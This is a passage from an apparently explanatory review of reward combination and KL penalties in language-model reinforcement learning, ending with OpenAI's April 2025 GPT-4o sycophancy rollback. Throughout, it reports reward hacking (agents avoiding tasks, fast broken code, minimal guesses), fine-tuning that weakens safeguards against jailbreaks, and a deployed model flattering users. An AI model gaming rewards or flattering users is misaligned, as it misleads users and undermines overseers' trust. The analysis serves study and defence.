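| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GRPO made all three models less accurate on AIME. GDPO reduced these drops in accuracy but didn't eliminate them. AIME is a small test, so a difference of a point or two may be chance, but GRPO's drops of 5 to 9 points are harder to attribute to chance because they appear on all three models.

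Reporting only the mean accuracy across the five maths test sets would have hidden much of this. The 1.5B model's mean was 51.7% before GRPO training and 51.8% afterwards, because gains on two of the easier sets offset the 6.7-point loss on AIME. The 7B model's mean also rose slightly, from 68.0% to 68.3%.

The training curves for the 1.5B model show that the length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward. The length reward reached nearly its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while the correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered, more strongly with GDPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

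The length reward stayed near its maximum throughout, even though the longest response in each batch grew sharply after step 400. A yes-or-no reward gives the same score to a response of 4,001 tokens as to one of 8,000, and rare violations barely lower its average. One violation among 512 responses, for example, leaves the average at 0.998. Liu and colleagues saw the change only because they also recorded the maximum length.

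### What separate normalisation cancels and amplifies

MO-GRPO treats all rewards equally, which is useful when their scales are arbitrary but harmful when the scales express a priority. If a developer multiplies a safety reward by 10 to make it count more, its standard deviation also grows tenfold, and dividing by it cancels the change. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem when one objective matters more than another, such as safety over style. GDPO avoids the cancellation by applying the weights after normalisation.

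Both methods also enlarge small differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO's effective weight on a reward is w/σ for each prompt, where w is the chosen weight and σ is the reward's standard deviation within the group. A reward that barely varies within the group therefore gets a very large weight, although one that is exactly constant has no effect.

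Suppose that only the first of four responses is correct and that their style scores differ by just 0.01.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.51 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.51 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.49 | 1.00 |

With separate normalisation, training reinforces the fourth response as strongly as the correct one. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) write in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that adding a small constant to the standard deviation handles nearly constant rewards. The standard deviation in this example is 0.005, so adding the 0.0001 that Olaleye and colleagues used would reduce the amplification by only 2%.

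*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) shows how badly amplification can go wrong, even in ordinary GRPO with summed rewards. Wang trained language models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent received 10 points for success and a second reward, multiplied by a small coefficient λ, for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. With λ = 0.1, the second reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, so it looked harmless.

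When all the attempts at a task fail, they all get the same success reward. If the prediction reward then accounts for most of the remaining variation, the advantage becomes

λ × (s − average s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − average s) / (standard deviation of s)

where s is the prediction score before multiplication. The developer's coefficient has cancelled. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate ended at 1% or less each time, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward. The agents' predictions had become perfect because the agents stayed in predictable situations instead of doing the tasks.

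Removing the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to 51.6%, whereas the same change eliminated correct formatting in the tool-use experiment. Without the division, a reward that varies little keeps its small influence, which helps if the reward is a distraction and hurts if it represents a real requirement. Wang also tried GDPO-style separate normalisation, with the prediction reward's contribution limited by λ. Training didn't collapse, but success was only 31.2% in one run and 42.2% in another.

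When rewards strongly conflict, normalising them separately can leave the model little to learn from. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, using a reward model that tended to favour long responses and a reward for matching the length of a reference response. On Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. They consider this the right outcome when both objectives matter, although it means the training achieved very little.

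Per-prompt normalisation may not be necessary. In the translation task, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before training, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the loss of accuracy, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. As with the multi-task losses, well-chosen fixed weights gave most of the benefit of an adaptive rule. But they need an extra measurement before training, and may fit badly if the training texts vary a lot in type.

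### Later tests of GDPO

Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues used it to train models that answer questions about images, and average accuracy was about 2% higher than with GRPO. Ye and colleagues also found it better than GRPO for training models to describe images.

*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for correct answers and for producing many tokens at once. Normalising the two rewards separately reduced the share of response pairs with nearly identical advantages and made training steadier, but accuracy still drifted downwards late in training until the team added a loss for imitating the model's own correct responses. They also had to discard prompts that the model never answered correctly, because only the speed reward varied on those prompts.

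*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, lists four failed attempts to use variants of GDPO. It attributes the failures to separate normalisation, which it says diluted the correctness signal. One attempt also ran out of memory and another crashed or was unstable, so the failures are weak evidence against the method itself.

Olaleye and colleagues repeated the tool-use comparison with a different setup and also tested their own method, WAS-PO, which removes correlations between the rewards before weighting them. They did this because adding correlated rewards that have been normalised separately counts their shared variation more than once. With four rewards, WAS-PO reached a weighted training reward of 1.306, compared with 1.257 for GDPO. It had the highest training reward of the three methods but the lowest accuracy on unseen prompts, at about 0.49 compared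 with 0.52 for both GDPO and GRPO.

Correcting for correlation between rewards can turn a positive weight negative. In a maths experiment with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The correction changed the weights to 2.94 and −2.01, so a correct answer without the required format had a higher advantage than one with it. The format reward fell from 0.67 at step 10 to 0.13 at step 500 while accuracy kept rising. The weighted training reward was also well below GDPO's, so here the failure was visible in the total.

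### Why a smaller length weight did little

If a length reward makes a model less accurate, the obvious response is to lower its weight, which Liu and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-R1-7B. With GRPO, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of AIME responses over the limit, which went from 2.1% to 2.3%. At 0.25, the share rose to 4.9% and accuracy recovered from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the 55.4% before training.

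Part of the reason is the same cancellation that Wang found. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong and two are short. With a length weight of w, the total rewards are w, w, 0 and 0. The average is w/2 and the standard deviation is w/√3, so the advantages are 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87 for any positive w. On problems the model can't yet solve, training therefore favours short wrong answers as strongly with a weight of 0.01 as with a weight of 1.

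GDPO preserves the weight within the group, but its final rescaling across the batch can partly cancel it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, whose method includes GDPO as a special case, shows that with a single reward the weight cancels completely, and that the advantages double if only a quarter of the prompts have any variation in reward. The same would happen in a batch where only the length reward varies.

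Difficulty matters too. Suppose that one kind of response is always short but always wrong, and another is correct 90% of the time but always too long. With equal weights, the first earns 1 on average and the second 0.9. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, in a simplified model, GRPO then converges to the easy kind, even if the other is much more likely at the start. The proof uses expected updates instead of random samples, and it covers every rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike and gives credit for earning just one.

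They then trained language models on correctness and an easier second reward, which required fewer than 200 tokens in maths and a running time under 60 milliseconds in programming. The table gives the share of unseen problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training | Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | Maths, Qwen3-4B | Code, Qwen3-1.7B | Code, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
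| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Sum, GRPO | 13.8% | 22.0% | 9.6% | 35.0% |
| Sum, no standard deviation | 17.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% | 39.1% |
| MO-GRPO | 15.1% | 21.7% | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| Second reward only if correct | 45.3% | 58.1% | 35.5% | 59.5% |

In programming, GRPO, MO-GRPO and the variant without the standard deviation all left the models worse than they started. The models learned to write fast programs that didn't work, and the total reward rose as they did so. Normalising the rewards separately didn't prevent this, because the problem wasn't a difference in scale between them.

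In maths, responses shrank to about nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the smaller model solved 20.2% of problems and the larger one 21.3%. A version of Moskovitz and colleagues' multiplier method also did poorly, at 14.0% and 22.2%.

Smaller weights mainly postponed the failure. In another experiment, the second reward credited any negative answer, as a faulty grader might. The smaller model ended up giving almost only negative answers at every weight the team tried between 0.1 and 0.5. The larger model avoided this at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

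### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward stops wrong answers from earning credit for being short. In Liu and colleagues' version, a response earns the length reward only if it is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short correct answer earns 2. If every response to a problem is wrong, all the totals are 0 and the reward doesn't favor shorter responses.

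The table compares this with lowering the weight. It shows AIME accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-7B, again with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. The starting model scored 55.4% (85.6%).

| Length reward paid for | Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any short response | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Any short response | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Short, correct responses | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
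| Short, correct responses | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

With GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy above the starting level and still removed most of the overlong responses. The benefit was less clear with GRPO, where the condition at full weight gave the same accuracy as lowering the weight to 0.25 without the condition, but left about six times as many responses over the limit. The condition also made the weight a more useful control, since lowering it now steadily relaxed the limit.

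Li, Woo and colleagues used nearly the same rule and got much larger gains (last row of their table). In maths, the conditional reward shortened responses by 33% on the smaller model and 44% on the larger one, compared with training on correctness alone, while the share of problems solved was 3 to 5 percentage points lower. The models still need a reward for correct but long answers. When the team rewarded only responses that were both correct and short, the share solved fell to 14.2% and 21.9%, about as low as with the plain sum.

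Someone also has to decide which reward the others should depend on. Li, Woo and colleagues automate this choice by training briefly on each reward alone and selecting the one that changes the model least. The method selected correctness in every setting they tested. They caution that a small change doesn't prove that a reward reflects what the developer wants, and that their method assumes a single main objective.

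That assumption is harder to defend for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer could give the helpfulness reward only to responses that a cost model scores as safe, so that a response's helpfulness could not offset its harm. But a harmless answer that the cost model wrongly flagged would lose its helpfulness reward as well, and a refusal would score higher.

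## Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The KL penalty uses one number to measure how far the model has drifted from the starting model. That number can stay at the developer's target while the model loses abilities or safeguards it had before training.

### A penalty that steers towards a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. They reduced the reward r for each response to

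r − β × ln(p/q)

where p and q are the response's probabilities under the tuned model and the starting model. Averaged over responses, this gives the usual KL penalty. It kept the responses varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. In the style tasks it also stood in for qualities that nobody scored: people judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

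With a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore used a controller that adjusts β as training proceeds:

e = (D − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

One experiment set a target of 8 nats (the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms) for D, the current divergence from the starting model. If D is 7, the capped relative error e is −0.125, and the penalty weight β falls by 1.25%. If D is 10, the relative error is 0.25, but e is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. β would rise by the same 2% if D were 80, and at that rate it takes about 35 updates to double.

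Like Safe RLHF's multiplier, the penalty weight β rises when the model drifts past its target. But β also keeps falling while the model has drifted less than the target amount, which encourages further drift whether or not it improves the text. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiments, models that drifted further from the starting model earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

Changing β also changes the penalised reward, even if the model stays the same. At a divergence of 8, raising β from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers the penalised reward by 0.4. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs with adaptive control in which the reward began to fall midway. The paper attributes this to the model having already moved so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but a much larger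 divergence.

According to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), steering towards a target is still the standard form of adaptive control. The paper's method transfers what one model learned in reinforcement learning to another, using a reward signal whose scale cannot be known in advance. Its controller therefore ignores the size of the divergence and adjusts the penalty according to whether the transferred reward is positive or negative.

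### What a divergence on target leaves out

Suppose tuning restricts a model to a set of responses that made up one in 3,000 of the starting model's outputs, without changing their relative frequencies. The tuned model's divergence from the starting model is ln 3,000, or about 8 nats, whether those responses were the starting model's best or its worst. So when a controller holds the divergence at 8 nats, the reward determines whether the responses get better or worse.

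The measurement also covers only the training prompts. Say the starting model refuses 95% of a certain kind of dangerous request and the tuned model refuses 50%. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, the divergence on those requests is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83

If such requests make up 1% of the training prompts, they add 0.0083 to the average, about a thousandth of a target of 8. If the developer trains only on maths problems, these requests add nothing. The lost refusals would appear in a separate test on dangerous requests, but not in the training log.

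### Three reference models in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues kept β fixed at 0.1 instead of adjusting it with a controller. Their records of drift still have gaps, the first of which comes from the choice of reference model. Alpaca-7B was the reference only in the first round. Each later round measured divergence from the model that the previous round had produced, so the logged figure restarted from zero.

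The table follows an imaginary model that refuses a larger share of some type of request after each round.

| Model | Share refused | Divergence from previous model | Divergence from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | – | – |
| After round 1 | 70% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After round 2 | 85% | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| After round 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The logged divergence shrinks each time, so training appears to be settling down even as the model moves further from the original. The logged figures add up to only 0.19, which understates the drift. Their sum can also overstate it. If a model moved to 70% and then back to 50%, there would be two positive logged divergences even though it ended where it began. Keeping a copy of the original model and also measuring the divergence from it would show how far the model had actually drifted.

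Dai and colleagues also split the penalty, subtracting half of it from the reward and adding the other half to the cost. Write k for ln(p/q), the drift on one response. Setting aside PPO's limits on the size of each update, the combined score is

[(reward − 0.05k) − λ × (cost + 0.05k)] / (1 + λ) = (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) − 0.05k

A log of the penalised reward would therefore contain only half of the penalty. The split keeps the weight on drift constant in the combined score, but the weight on reward falls as λ rises. One nat of drift cancels out 0.05 points of reward when λ is 0, 0.10 points when λ is 1 and 0.50 points when λ is 9. When the model meets the harm limit and λ falls, the drift penalty also shrinks relative to the reward for helpfulness, although β has not changed.

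The third gap concerns old training data. RLHF had made OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models worse on some public benchmarks, and OpenAI responded by mixing pretraining data back into the training. Dai and colleagues took the same approach, but they had no access to their model's pretraining data, so they used Alpaca's 52,000 instruction examples instead. The extra loss therefore protected behaviour on those instructions more directly than knowledge from pretraining. The weight of this loss fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third, as the reference model was moving away from the original.

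These gaps in measurement don't show that the Beaver models lost anything. A smaller weight may have been enough by the third round, and both human evaluators and GPT-4 found Beaver-v3 more helpful than Alpaca-7B. But Dai and colleagues preferred judging responses to specific prompts over running traditional benchmarks, so their results don't show whether three rounds of training reduced the model's knowledge or reasoning ability.

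### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

More recent work has mostly studied the opposite loss, where training a model in a useful skill makes it less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on maths problems, sentiment classification and code. The *attack success rate*, the share of hostile prompts that get a harmful response, rose even though the data contained nothing harmful, and adding some harmful examples raised it further. The paper treats this as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains the loss of safeguards during maths training the same way.

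A few examples can cause most of the harm from fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment by He and colleagues, who searched ordinary data for examples whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on 100 of them raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Some of the loss comes from poor training settings and can be avoided. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, without making the model less useful. However, it counted unsafe responses by matching keywords, which can misclassify unusually worded refusals.

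### Six ways to fine-tune on the same task

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of training objective affects how much safety a model loses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four other models on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens of data. The six objectives were:

- *supervised fine-tuning*, which imitates the example answers
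- *DPO*, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers
- *ORPO*, which combines imitation with such pairs
- *conditional fine-tuning*, which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt
- *inoculation prompting*, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in half of the training prompts, so that the model associates it with the request
- *KL-regularised fine-tuning*, which adds a penalty for drift.

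They measured the attack success rate with five jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also asked questions that reveal narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic attitudes. The table shows the results for the Llama model after maths training, with the attack figures averaged over all amounts of data.

| Objective | Attack success rate | Change in attitudes with the most data |
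|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | Clearly worse |
| DPO | 9.1% | Clearly worse |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | Clearly worse |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | Somewhat worse |
| ORPO | 6.8% | None detected |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% | None detected |

The KL penalty kept the model's attitudes stable but had the highest average attack success rate, so a developer who watched only one of these measures would have ranked it either first or last. Inoculation prompting raises a similar problem, because its attack figures don't measure the change in attitudes. With 800,000 tokens of data, it gave 73.5% accuracy on maths and a 9.3% attack success rate, which looks like a good compromise next to ORPO's 60.0% and 8.7%. Most of the standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias would not have detected the change in attitudes either, since scores on them stayed largely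 stable.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the objectives hardly differ with little data, but that with more data, ORPO and the KL penalty substantially limit the growth in vulnerability. For the KL penalty, the averages seem inconsistent with this conclusion. If all the objectives start out alike and the penalty helps later, its average should be lower than that of supervised fine-tuning, but it is three points higher. On the other three subjects, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points, so the choice of objective made no clear difference there.

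The comparison also favours DPO and ORPO. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe responses among the rejected answers for these methods, which gave them information about safety that supervised fine-tuning lacked. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have produced different results.

### Measuring drift on the behaviour to be kept

A developer who knows which behaviour to protect can apply the penalty to prompts that call for that behaviour instead of to the training prompts. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this approach with six others. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to confine the bad behaviour to medicine.

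Simply mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour outside medicine. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty calculated on the same examples gave a better trade-off, and DPO did about as well. More elaborate methods, such as restricting the updates to a "safety-aligned" part of the parameter space, did worse.

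The difference between mixing and the penalty is surprising, since both use the same examples. A likely reason is that they train the model towards different targets. Mixing trains it to reproduce the recorded answers, which may not be what the starting model would have written. The penalty is lowest when the model gives each possible next word the same probability as the starting model did, so it preserves the starting model's behaviour on those prompts in much more detail.

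In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always correct. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, even to problems it solved correctly when asked directly. This time the best method was to remove the part of each update that conflicted with the protected examples. The KL penalty was promising too, but results varied widely across the six random seeds.

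The coverage of the examples matters as much as the method. Corrections of false claims about capital cities did little to stop the model from confirming wrong divisors. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour for each combination of a point and a trigger word, then reversed the rule only for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on all the other words fell from 100% to zero. When they added examples with a single word from another category, such as food, the model got that word right again but still failed on other words from the same category. Testing only the added word would have wrongly suggested that the old skill was intact.

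*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests whether a KL penalty towards a safe reference model prevents misbehaviour outside the training subject while still letting the model learn harmless tasks and give coherent answers. A penalty strong enough to freeze the model would prevent the misbehaviour but also stop the model from learning those tasks.

### Penalties that follow an estimate of risk

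A fixed penalty restrains harmless and dangerous updates equally. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the penalty's strength, β, to the estimated risk. For example, if β is 0.1 times a risk score between 0 and 1, a batch that scores 0.9 gets a β of 0.09. A batch that scores 0.05 gets a β of 0.005, which leaves the model almost free to change.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* adjusts training more finely, within each response. A guardrail model, normally used to filter out unsafe text, estimates how the risk changes as the response continues. Training then gives more weight to the safe parts and suppresses the unsafe ones.

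Both methods depend on accurate estimates of risk. The risk of the 100 examples that He and colleagues found is hard to estimate because they look like ordinary data. *Follow the Gradient* notes that standard toxicity filters and safety judges struggle to detect such examples. A rule that relied on one of these filters would relax the penalty for the data that did the most damage, much as Safe RLHF lowers λ when its cost model misses harm. Testing the model's refusals during training would catch this, because it measures the model's behaviour instead of the apparent risk of the data.

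### High reward, low divergence and no gain in quality

Keeping the divergence very small doesn't guarantee that a rising reward means better responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and examines the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*. In that case, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so.

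Suppose the starting model's responses have an error above t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. The tuned model raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| Threshold t | Share of extreme responses | Divergence | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 20 |

As the extreme responses become rarer and more extreme, the divergence approaches zero but the gain in reward stays the same. If the errors are unrelated to quality, quality does not change. In the last row, 999 responses in 1,000 are ordinary, so a developer who read a few samples would probably notice nothing, but a histogram of the rewards would reveal the extreme values.

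Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, such a model ends up no better than the starting model. The theorem does not show that training will find such a model. Under an ordinary fixed penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, which leaves room for real improvement.

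Kwa and colleagues are more worried about controllers that hold the divergence from the starting model at a target. Under such a controller, a model can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme. This uses up more of the permitted divergence, but the model can compensate by letting its ordinary responses fall back to the starting model's quality. Kwa and colleagues consider this outcome likely when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, but their argument is informal.

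The result reverses when the errors are not heavy-tailed and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. Weakening the penalty then makes the best model's true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that errors probably do depend on quality in practice. They suggest this dependence is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation even though reward models seem to lack heavy tails.

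To check the tails, the team examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked roughly normally distributed, with one ambiguous case when the input was random text. The team then searched for text that the larger model would score highest. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of responses would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, the opposite of the pattern in the table. They could search only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

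Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, and many of the rewards in the GRPO experiments were limited in this way. But a limited reward can misrepresent the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, for which a few huge gains and losses matter most. Once a loss is large enough to bring the reward to its minimum, the agent has no reason to avoid a larger one.

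## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

The failures described so far happened in experiments, but in April 2025 a similar one reached the public through ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy as a way for a model to look good to human evaluators without giving better responses.

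According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considered this a possible safety risk, especially for people with mental health problems or a strong emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI withdrew the update within days:

- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI released the update in stages.
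- **26–27 April:** Staff monitored usage and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May and describes both the training and the checks before release. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

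### How the update weakened the primary reward

OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's responses.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' votes probably made the model more sycophantic still, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable response.

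Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering one. Each change alone leaves the honest response ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put the flattering response ahead by 0.2.

| Changes included | Honest response's lead |
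|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Any one | 0.6 |
| Any two | 0.2 |
| All three | −0.2 |

Training would favour the honest response when each change was tested separately, but the flattering response when the changes were combined. The effects of real changes may not simply add up, and some of OpenAI's changes, such as memory, were not rewards. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

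Votes contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who votes right after reading a response can't yet know how well its advice will work. A user might give ChatGPT a thumbs-up for praising a bad business plan, only for the plan to fail months later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

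### What OpenAI did not publish

The posts don't give the reward weights or say that a rule set them automatically. The case therefore shows one reward weakening the influence of another, but it doesn't show automatic balancing failing.

They also don't explain how the primary reward lost influence. Its share of the total weight may have fallen. If that share had been 80%, and the new reward took 20% of the total while the existing rewards shrank in proportion, it would have fallen to 64%. The primary reward's weight could also have stayed the same while the new reward favoured the opposite responses, or varied more from one response to another, as readability did in the translation experiments.

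The causal explanation is also tentative. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the reward based on user votes. Doing so would show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward rather than the other changes.

### What each check found before release

OpenAI's tests of the combined model included an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users tried the new version so the company could compare it with the existing one.

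| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testing | Staff impressions from long sessions with the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
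| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and the company's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

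The expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh favourable test results against a vague sense that something was wrong. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, but later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up votes, and the test also used those votes as one sign of success. If flattery wins votes, it raises both the reward and the test results. Scoring a fine-tuned model with the reward model that trained it has the same weakness.

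Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have removed this bias. Breaking the votes down by topic might not have helped much either, since people who ask for personal advice may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. The test needed a separate judgement of whether the model agreed with users when it should have disagreed.

OpenAI's release rules also favoured measured results over testers' judgement. Poor results on the main safety evaluations could block a launch, while OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (made-up facts) and deception more to track progress. It had no comparably formal process for assessing personality and general behaviour, so testers' doubts had little effect unless someone chose to act on them.

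The case resembles a hidden decline in honesty. The main evidence for a decline is OpenAI's own judgement and its decision to withdraw the update. Its posts gave no sycophancy score for either version, so the size of the decline is unknown. The people who approved the release had not identified what the model was losing, so they did not knowingly accept a trade-off.

### What OpenAI promised to change

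In its first post, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, adjust both its training and its system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let more people test models before release. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities, since no single default could suit everyone.

The second post made more specific commitments about releases. OpenAI said it would:

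- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes run an early test with users who volunteer to give feedback
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

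The last promise addressed a separate mistake. OpenAI expected the effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

### Sycophancy becomes a training objective

OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. Preventing sycophancy therefore no longer depended only on a more general reward.

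The company also published scores on a fixed set of messages that resembled real conversations and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Reduction from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main, the faster model | 0.052 | 64% |
| gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model | 0.040 | 72% |

This comparison used the latest version of GPT-4o, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn, so the table doesn't show how sycophantic the April update was. The scores may also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score.

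In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in a random sample of gpt-5-main responses than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how common sycophancy remained. A fall from 10% of responses to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both 70% reductions.

OpenAI reported other qualities separately, which revealed some declines. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main did significantly worse on difficult prompts involving threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although staff who reviewed the sexual content judged the violations to be of low severity. These results don't link the declines to the sycophancy reward, but an average across all the tests could have hidden them.

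### Users who preferred the old personality

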